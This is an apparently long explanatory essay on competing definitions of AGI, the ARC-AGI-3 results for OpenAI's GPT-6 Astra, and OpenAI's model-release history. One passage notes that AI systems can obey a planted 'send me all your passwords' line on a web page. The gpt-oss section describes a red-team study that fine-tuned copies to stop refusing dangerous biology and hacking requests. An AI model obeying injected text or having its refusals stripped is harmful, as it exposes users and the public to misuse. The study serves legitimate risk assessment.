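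As outside support, Fourati notes that 24% is fairly close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of Chollet's grid puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence because the percentage depends on how hard the puzzles are, and an easier set might have matched the 58% instead.

However, Fourati is right about the underlying problem, because strengths make up for some weaknesses but not others. A manager who reads slowly can still run a company if her judgement is good, but one who forgets every meeting probably can't. We can't use an exponent to work out which weaknesses can be made up for, so the full profile is more useful than either average.

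### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

Two years earlier, *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, rated systems on two axes, generality and performance, instead of setting a single pass mark. A narrow system does one task or a small set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The performance axis runs from "emerging" to "superhuman". In between, a "competent" system does at least as well as the median adult with the relevant skill, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile of such adults, and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. The paper rated AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as general but only emerging.

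Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool under a person's full control to an agent that works by itself. More capable systems make more autonomy possible, but people still decide how much to allow. A law firm could use the same expert-level system to advise its lawyers or to negotiate contracts unsupervised. Under OpenAI's charter, the system might count as AGI only when it negotiates unsupervised.

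A general system has to reach a level on most tasks, but Morris and colleagues did not supply the list of tasks. In March 2026 a DeepMind team that again included Morris proposed a way to build one. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which covers speech, text and actions
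- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and managing one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these. Mathematics is not a separate faculty. Speed is measured separately because it depends partly on hardware.

Burnell and colleagues would give the same private tests to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. For each of ten faculties, they would report the share of people the system outperforms, without adding up the results. A system below the median in even one faculty is likely to struggle with some real tasks. They would want further scrutiny even of a system in the 99th percentile on all ten.

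This standard is easier than the 2023 levels in some fields because of its comparison group. The median adult can't read an X-ray, so a system could beat most of the sample at this and still be useless to a hospital. Morris and colleagues would compare it with people trained to read X-rays. The human sample does fill a gap, though. Burnell and colleagues say that existing efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

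Burnell and colleagues also test the whole system, including its built-in tools. A system that keeps notes between sessions could then get credit for remembering, which it might not get under Hendrycks and colleagues' rules. Burnell and colleagues admit that this is awkward, because a model will seem more intelligent whenever someone improves the software around it.

So far there are no real profiles to compare, and Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three invented systems. They found large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to create the missing tests.

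### Whether human tests work on machines

A test of human ability may reveal much less about a machine than about a person. Psychologists can learn something about how well a person learns from a short vocabulary test, because people who know many rare words have usually read widely, understood what they read and remembered it. A language model can define rare words because its developer trained it on an enormous amount of text. It can define "perspicacious" correctly and still retain nothing about the user who asked. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

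We can look for this problem by checking whether machines' scores vary together as people's do. Krakauer collected published results for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 AI benchmarks and treated the models like people taking a battery of tests. All 28 pairs of benchmarks with enough data were positively correlated. Among the 19 models with results on five main benchmarks, one general factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40–60% in people.

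This result makes machines look more consistent across subjects than people are, partly because developers build each model to beat the last one. Early models therefore tend to score low in every subject, and later ones high. A class of children aged from five to fifteen would produce a strong general factor for much the same reason. After removing the improvement over time, Krakauer gets 77%.

The general factor also weakened quickly. It explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among models from the following six months. Krakauer thinks this happened because companies stopped using the same approach and began to specialise, for example in writing code. Each period had only seven models with complete data, so the size of the drop is quite uncertain. On a smaller set of four benchmarks, the general factor explained 64% of the variation among the latest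 models, but that result is based on only four models.

Krakauer also finds that seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks turn negative once the general factor is removed. He concludes that models specialise, gaining one ability partly at the expense of another. Most of this pattern follows from the arithmetic of removing the factor. His general factor weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so after it is subtracted, each model's five remainders add up to about zero, and if one is above zero, others must be below. Even without any trade-offs, we would expect an average correlation of around −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Models that are unusually good at competition mathematics also tend to be good at graduate-level science, and those that are good at school arithmetic tend to be good at coding.

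Between Krakauer's two periods, the general factor weakened but the average benchmark score rose from 59% to 80%. The weaker factor doesn't mean that models are moving away from AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, because they use "general" to mean broad, whereas in psychology general intelligence is a pattern across many test-takers.

Krakauer's results make it risky to infer untested abilities from an AI model's scores. Psychologists have repeatedly found a general factor in people since 1904, across many populations and sets of tests, so they can reasonably predict a good deal from a few scores. In AI models, the factor changed within about a year. Krakauer used AI benchmarks rather than human ability tests, so his evidence bears only indirectly on the AGI score, but there is no obvious reason to expect human tests to give more stable results. He also cites a larger study by Ilić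 and Gignac, which covered 591 models and found a general factor of about 66%. They thought the scores were a better measure of achievement, meaning acquired knowledge, than of intelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues have a good reply. They agree that reasoning tests, which predict a great deal about people, may not predict as much about AI. This is why they give reasoning no more weight than any other domain and treat each result as a measure of that ability alone. A system that can't recall a phone number after two days lacks that ability, whatever else is true of people who can't. On this view the list is a checklist, and its users don't have to assume that the abilities on it are correlated.

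The reply answers much of the objection, but a few of the scoring rules still rely on patterns of ability found in people. Giving full marks in science for two subjects out of three makes sense for people, since someone who is excellent at physics and biology can usually manage some chemistry, but a machine with the same strengths might not be able to.

The choice of items is a bigger problem. Psychologists identified these abilities by studying how people differ, so they missed things that every healthy adult can do. For example, an office worker who reads "send me all your passwords" on a web page doesn't mistake it for an order from her boss. An AI system can make that mistake, but no intelligence test checks for it. Hendrycks and colleagues did add a few questions about things that AI models tend to get wrong, such as how many times "r" appears in "raspberry". To find the rest, researchers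 will have to study how machines fail.

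## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

Tests of human ability measure what a system can do, but not how much training it needed. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) takes training into account by defining a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a nearly perfect score on a test that Chollet helped design around this idea, and OpenAI's president told reporters that the AGI era had begun.

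### Skill and learning

Suppose Ana and Ben, who have never driven, take lessons in the same town. Ana passes her test after 15 hours and Ben after 60. They end up equally skilled, but Ana needed a quarter of the experience, so by Chollet's definition she is more intelligent. Carl passes after five hours because he grew up driving tractors. Chollet calls such a head start "priors", and we would have to allow for it before comparing Carl with Ana. We would also have to consider how much the test differs from the lessons, since passing on the streets where you practised is much easier than passing in a country where everyone drives on the other side.

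Memorised skills count for little under this definition. A program that stores the answer to every question in an exam will get full marks, but it will fail if the questions change. Chollet argued that unlimited practice or built-in knowledge can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it can barely generalise.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, includes a speaker who doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" comes down to learning efficiency, though he grants that efficient learning is one sign of it. A seventy-year-old judge may learn a new card game more slowly than her grandson but still give better advice about a contract. Chollet would call her judgement a skill that her intelligence produced over decades, but the distinction between skill and intelligence may not matter to someone who wants a contract checked.

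### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests. The foundation's paper on the newest test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can, and just as efficiently. The first two versions used the coloured-grid puzzles, and the foundation believes frontier models improved at them partly by training on enormous numbers of similar puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, for example, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". The prompt contained only the numbers and never mentioned ARC-AGI, so the model had probably learned the colour code from its training data.

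ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, most of them secret. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so players can't rely on associations such as green meaning "go". Models get a prompt telling them they are playing a game and should try to win, plus a line or two on how to reply.

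Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on the first attempt. This is why the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, though a typical person may not be able to. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

A model's score on each level depends on how many actions it takes compared with a human baseline, roughly the median for the people who completed that level. The foundation divides the human number by the model's number and squares the result. In the paper's example, a person finishes a level in 10 actions and a model needs 100. Ten divided by 100 is 0.1, and 0.1 squared is 0.01, so the model gets 1% for the level. With 20 actions it would have got 25%. (On the official leaderboard the model in the example would get nothing,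 because the foundation stops a model at five times the human number, which here is 50 actions.)

A model that plays more efficiently than people can earn up to 115% on a level, which partly makes up for levels where it is slower. The paper gives this limit in its text, but its formula would allow 132% because it applies the limit before squaring. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring program, gives a formula that applies the limit after squaring, so the maximum is 115%.

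Later levels also carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15 for the last. A model that plays the first three levels as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. A model that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that a model finished 60% of the games.

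The score counts only moves in the game, not the model's earlier training or its thinking between moves, which can last as long as its budget allows. Under Chollet's definition, practice on similar games would count as experience, like Ben's extra hours of lessons. The foundation can't see how much a developer has trained its model on similar games, so it tries to make that practice less useful by keeping the secret games unlike the public ones.

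### From 0.50% to 99.9% in six months

No frontier model reached 1% when the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% under scoring rules revised in April. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) reports that the foundation had been comparing models with the second-best human on each level and switched to the median human, which is more lenient. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

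Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and on 24 July ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% for Anthropic's newest model. The foundation had time to test the model at only one setting, so it might have done better at another. On 3 September, the day OpenAI launched Astra, the foundation published two sets of results for it, one from each of two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model in a test, which manages what the model can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the scores by how much reasoning the testers let the model do.

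| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

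With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept very compact notes on each game. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded the time, the player's position, what the player was carrying and which way it was facing. The foundation found that once a frontier model has worked out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

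Astra is much less efficient in terms of cost. The 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games in that test set. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from better learning in general. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 did no better than two other models. OpenAI could also have trained Astra on similar games. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI states that the test settings did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that assurance doesn't cover the training.

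The launch post also shows Astra scoring about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad average of other tests (61.2 against 60.9). If Astra's learning had improved as much as its ARC-AGI-3 score suggests, we might have expected a larger difference on these tests. But this doesn't prove that Astra was trained for the games, because under Chollet's definition a system can get much better at learning new things without knowing more than before.

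### Whether the model or the software earned the score

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After each move, the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning, so the model had to work the game out again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part.

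OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier thinking, and compaction replaces old parts of the record with a summary instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. The Provider Adapter gives Astra the same two features.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes Astra's result mostly to the software. It highlights that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. This is a little puzzling, because a model that isn't reasoning should have little reasoning to retain. Compaction may account for most of the gain at that setting, but we can't tell because the foundation published no separate results for retained reasoning and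 compaction.

In March the foundation refused to use harnesses for official scores, arguing that a real AGI would not need "task-specific external handholding". It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tested them on the others. With one harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a game the harness's builders hadn't seen, but stayed at 0% on another. The builders had evidently put some of their own understanding of the games into the harness.

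But OpenAI's two settings weren't written specifically for these games. In July, Chollet ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but considered general settings fair if they "are available to all API users", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A paying customer can turn on both settings for Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, while The Next Web says that any developer can call its features. Both can be true if Live Science means that Anthropic can't run Claude on OpenAI's servers.

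Astra's high score is mostly due to the model itself. With the same two settings, Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the secret ones on which Astra scored 99.9%. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. The adapter can preserve a model's conclusions about a game but can't reach any itself.

The adapter allows a fairer comparison between Astra and people, because the human testers kept their memories between moves, but the Standard harness is fairer for comparing Astra with other companies' models. However, OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%, and only a footnote disclosed that Astra had used different settings. The foundation now reports both kinds of score but still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

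Closed models such as Astra can't enter the foundation's official competition, because entries have to run without internet access and the models' developers keep the weights. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports an official score of 16.53 on the competition's secret games, under a nine-hour limit. The competition uses different games, so the score is only a rough sign of how far competition entries are behind Astra.

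### Who says that AGI has arrived

OpenAI's launch post claimed that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that the test is now too easy to measure further progress, but it did not claim that Astra is AGI. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and suggested that it was "sort of" here, Information Age reported.

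Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. He had already said so in March (Kahn, 2026), when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5%. OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI (Fortune, 2026). Huang clearly does, though that doesn't make him wrong. The larger problem is that he didn't define AGI, so it's hard to know what would count as evidence against his claim.

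The foundation declined to call Astra AGI. It had warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and repeated that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. Its definition requires a system to learn *any* skill a human can, and no set of short puzzle games could establish that, so the foundation can replace a test that a machine has passed without changing its definition. People can solve most of the games in a few minutes, whereas learning to be an electrician takes years. ARC-AGI-3 can therefore provide good evidence that a system isn't AGI, but not proof that it is.

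Marcus (2026) made a similar point on launch day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He called the model impressive and was pleased that it built symbolic models of the games, an approach he had recommended for years. He thought the most important unknown was how robust this ability is, and he expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. He also asked whether Astra could do any of the ten tasks in his 2024 bet with Miles Brundage. By 6 September he estimated that it might be able to do one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

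The bet may be too hard to serve as a test of AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the ten tasks describe something closer to superintelligence, and that Marcus had helped write a different definition, the one based on human ability tests. This is a fair criticism of the bet, but it doesn't answer Marcus's doubts about robustness. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales shares those doubts. He told Information Age he was sure there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't.

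Other academics think AGI has already arrived. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued this in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February, seven months before Astra. They begin with Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by its conversation, and argue that today's systems would have satisfied him. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent". They think people resist this conclusion out of confusion about the concept or because they hold machines to unfair, human-centred standards.

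*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". If general intelligence only means being able to handle many kinds of problem, few people would dispute that chatbots have had it for years. AGI usually also means matching people across most of those problems, and a good conversation is weak evidence of that. Chen and colleagues are right that we shouldn't demand more of a machine than of a person, since no single person can do everything either. But most people can remember what they were taught a few days earlier, so it is fair to ask the same of a machine.

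### Astra under the four families of definition

| Family | Threshold | Evidence about Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Tests of office and computer tasks, but no comparison with workers across most jobs | No evidence |
| Performance level, lowest rung | On a par with unskilled humans on a wide range of tasks | ChatGPT already qualified in 2023 | Pass |
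| Performance level, "competent" | At least as good as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks | No agreed list of tasks | No evidence |
| Psychometric | 100% on ten human abilities | No published score | No evidence |
| Learning efficiency, in ARC-AGI-3 games | Learns new games with as few actions as people | 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, 62.7% with the Standard harness | Pass with the first, fail with the second |
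| Learning efficiency, in full | Learns any skill a human can, as efficiently | Short puzzle games only | No evidence |

Astra would probably fail the psychometric test. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it can keep notes when a long task overflows its context window, but the test measures memory in a new session without external aids. Whether Astra would meet the economic definition is harder to guess. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's score. That is rapid progress, but the launch post includes no human score for comparison.

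*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies several definitions more systematically to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under a definition based on task performance, and not under those based on ability tests or learning efficiency. The claim could not be judged under the economic definition without data on whether AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones argues that three well-known definitions measure different quantities rather than giving different estimates of the same one. The paper is a preprint whose single author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so another researcher might classify some of them differently.

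Aguilera Briones concludes that better evidence about AI systems cannot by itself end the disagreement. The Astra case supports this, since Brockman and the foundation drew opposite conclusions from the same test results. But evidence can change the verdict under a single definition. In March every frontier model clearly failed on learning efficiency, and by September the argument was about which harness to use. If a future system did every job better than people and learned new ones faster, it would pass under all four families of definitions, and the choice between them would matter much less.

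### How the definition changes the forecast

Until then, the definition strongly affects when people expect AGI. Aguilera Briones cites survey results in which experts gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but a 50% chance of the full automation of labour only by 2116. Machines that met the first description could do all the work in the second, so the 69-year gap should come only from adoption, such as changing the law or persuading patients to accept a robot surgeon. That seems very long for adoption alone, so the experts were probably also responding to how each question was worded.

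In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, expected a weaker kind of AGI ("weakly general AI") in 2028 and a stronger kind (the "first general AI system") in 2032. An expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's definition is stricter, requiring AI to beat a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Some of the gap between 2032 and 2050 must come from asking different people, so the difference between the two Metaculus dates is a better measure of the definition's effect. All of these forecasts predate Astra. AI first learned ARC-AGI-3's games as efficiently as people in September 2026.

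## OpenAI's release practice from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the AGI claims of September 2026, is closed, and OpenAI lets only a small group use the model's full hacking abilities. When the company began in 2015, it encouraged its staff to publish their work. It has since used every one of the five steps of release except full open source, and it has usually explained its choice. We can compare those explanations with what OpenAI knew about its models at the time and what it stood to earn from them.

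### The founders' emails

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). When they and their colleagues announced the nonprofit that December, OpenAI (2015) wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It said it would "strongly" encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. OpenAI did not promise to publish everything, or to publish a human-level AI if it built one.

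Three weeks later Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, warned Musk by email that open-sourcing AI could be very dangerous, and linked to a blog post called *Should AI Be Open?* Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, sent Musk his thoughts on it in a message that Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprints from the court file. The post described a scenario in which AI might improve very suddenly and a safe AI might be harder to build than an unsafe one. In that case, Sutskever wrote, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI got closer. Musk replied "Yup" to the message, which also said that the "Open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that the company didn't have to share the science.

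Sutskever added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Many researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publications build reputations. OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, its reply to Musk's first lawsuit, as proof that Musk had never expected it to open-source AGI, but ended the quotation just before the mention of recruitment. The whole email is awkward for both sides, because Musk had agreed that OpenAI would become less open, and OpenAI's early openness was partly a way to hire people.

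OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it expected to publish less, but that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

### Bostrom's theory of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the case for and against openness in more detail in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He wrote mainly about source code and scientific ideas, because few people were yet debating downloadable weights. He thought openness was mostly good in the short term, because people can copy software and ideas at almost no cost. He saw two harder problems with highly advanced AI. The control problem is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is how to get the people who own it to use it for the common good.

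Openness helps with part of the political problem, because a small group is less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI if everyone knows how to build it. But it makes the control problem worse. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the leader. The leader then has less time to pause for safety work and is less able to adopt safety measures that slow its system down.

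A developer that is nine months ahead of its nearest rival and needs six months to add safety controls to a finished system can do that work and still be first by three months. If publishing its methods has cut its lead to two months, a rival that skips the safety work will beat it by four months. Bostrom expected that, with enough rivals, at least one would skip it.

This argument depends on several assumptions. The first is that some safety work can only be done when the system is nearly complete. If researchers could finish it years earlier and publish it, a close race would be less dangerous, and Bostrom thought that sharing safety techniques was almost always good. The second is that the leader uses its lead to work on safety. If it uses the nine months to sign up customers instead, secrecy doesn't make the system any safer. The third is that rivals are short of ideas rather than chips,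 because publishing an algorithm doesn't help them much if they don't have the chips to run it. Bostrom didn't know whether ideas or chips would be the bottleneck.

His conclusion also depends on whose interests count. He gave great weight to avoiding a catastrophe that would prevent all future generations from existing. Someone who cared mainly about people alive today might accept more of that risk to get the benefits sooner.

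Bostrom also saw safety advantages in openness. A developer can more easily fool itself about whether its AI is safe than about whether it works, so outside critics are especially useful for safety. Developers also have less reason to rush if they expect to share in the benefits no matter who wins the race.

He considered starting open and closing later, roughly as Sutskever had proposed. Early openness gives away little, because the ideas would have spread by the critical moment anyway. But if a developer can close whenever it likes, its openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share advanced AI.

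### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI first withheld a major model on safety grounds in February 2019. The model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion weights and could write coherent paragraphs after learning to predict the next word on eight million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. The company withheld the full model's weights, the data and the training code, and released a smaller version that MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full size. OpenAI wasn't sure this was right and knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to gain time for a discussion.

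The digital rights group EFF agreed that the risks deserved debate but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Others accused the company of generating hype, according to KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). The magazine The Gradient ran both a defence of the decision to withhold the model and a plea to publish it.

In May OpenAI switched to what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and watching how people used them. By August, when it released a version half the full size, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nvidia had also trained a similar model with 8.3 billion weights. Researchers at Cornell had found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI said this finding made it more cautious.

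OpenAI still published the full GPT-2 model in November. On a ten-point scale, readers rated its text only slightly more credible than the previous version's (6.91 against 6.72). Another partner had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This offered limited reassurance, because OpenAI had studied the public's use of the smaller versions, and well-made fake text is hard to spot. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

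OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is fairly good evidence that its caution was sincere. The company had no product to protect in 2019, and it published the full weights four months after Microsoft agreed to invest.

### GPT-3, GPT-4 and the turn to secrecy

OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020 through an API, its first commercial product, and never published the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this: selling access would help pay for its research, the models were too large for most organisations to run, and it could respond to misuse by changing or cutting off access. At first it admitted only approved customers and reviewed their applications before they went live. In September it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products.

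The argument about size was weak, because a small business that couldn't run GPT-3 itself could have rented it from any company that hosted the weights. The argument about misuse was much better. OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that it had worked with Microsoft to find and stop state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If those hackers had downloaded the weights, they could have run the models without contacting OpenAI's servers. In the same document, OpenAI quoted its 2020 reasons about money and misuse but left out the one about size.

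With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI began to withhold basic facts about its model as well as the weights. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the model's size, hardware, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Sutskever told *The Verge* that OpenAI's earlier policy of sharing its research was a mistake, saying "Flat out, we were wrong." He expected that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. But he admitted that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", according to *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023). Mollman suggested that legal risk was another motive, because artists were already suing other AI companies over their training data.

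A month later, Sutskever told an audience at Stanford that OpenAI was already closed, although current models were not yet that capable (Stanford eCorner, *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI*, 2023). He had predicted in 2016 that danger would make OpenAI less open, but he was now saying that it had closed before its models were very dangerous.

A rival developer can learn a lot from the number of chips that trained GPT-4, but a fraudster has little use for it. On Bostrom's theory, there could still be a safety reason to withhold the number, since helping rivals shortens the leader's lead. That theory is convenient for a leading company because it lets the company present a business secret as a safety measure. We can't tell whether the secrecy made anyone safer without knowing how OpenAI used the extra time.

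### gpt-oss

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a strong reasoning model. In a Reddit Q&A soon afterwards, someone asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing some weights. He replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. Vice quotes him as adding that some of his colleagues disagreed and that it wasn't the company's highest priority. He also acknowledged that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead.

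Naveen Rao, a vice president at the software company Databricks, saw a commercial motive for OpenAI to release an open-weight model. He told Fortune (2025) that value was moving from models to the systems companies build around them. An open-weight model would give OpenAI a presence among customers who didn't want ChatGPT or the API.

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2. The larger model has about 117 billion weights and runs on a single high-end chip, and its licence lets anyone use it commercially. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that it came close to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller closed models, on coding and tool use. OpenAI released its new flagship, GPT-5, the same month but kept its weights private.

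Before the release, OpenAI tried to find out how much harm a skilled attacker could do with the larger model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they trained copies of gpt-oss to stop refusing dangerous requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They compared these copies with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. OpenAI did not release the altered copies.

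The altered copies of gpt-oss refused almost nothing and kept their general abilities, so OpenAI's refusal training would not stop this kind of attacker. In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse than o3 on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3–5 points better than DeepSeek's model. It was weaker than o3 at hacking.

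OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model would give novices real help in creating known biological threats. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, concluded that gpt-oss stayed below that level even after the extra training. Wallace and colleagues added that the release might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open models.

This was a much better test than the usual one at the time, which checked how often the released version refused unsafe requests. The researchers gave the rival open models no similar training, so the comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead in dangerous ability. However, most of the biology tests are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and OpenAI was judging its own product, although outside experts reviewed the method. The results also apply only to the techniques of 2025, and downloaded copies will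 still be around when attackers have better techniques.

Another weakness of comparing a new model with existing open models is that small improvements add up. If ten developers in turn each publish a model three points better than the best one available, each can say its release adds very little, but together they add 30 points. A fixed limit such as "High" avoids this problem as long as nobody moves it. OpenAI used both kinds of test for gpt-oss.

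### Who can use GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical" ability in cybersecurity, the level above "High". Reuters reported that the company paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI said Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level, and two days later it began releasing it.

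| Who | What they can use |
|---|---|
| A small group of testers | The full hacking abilities |
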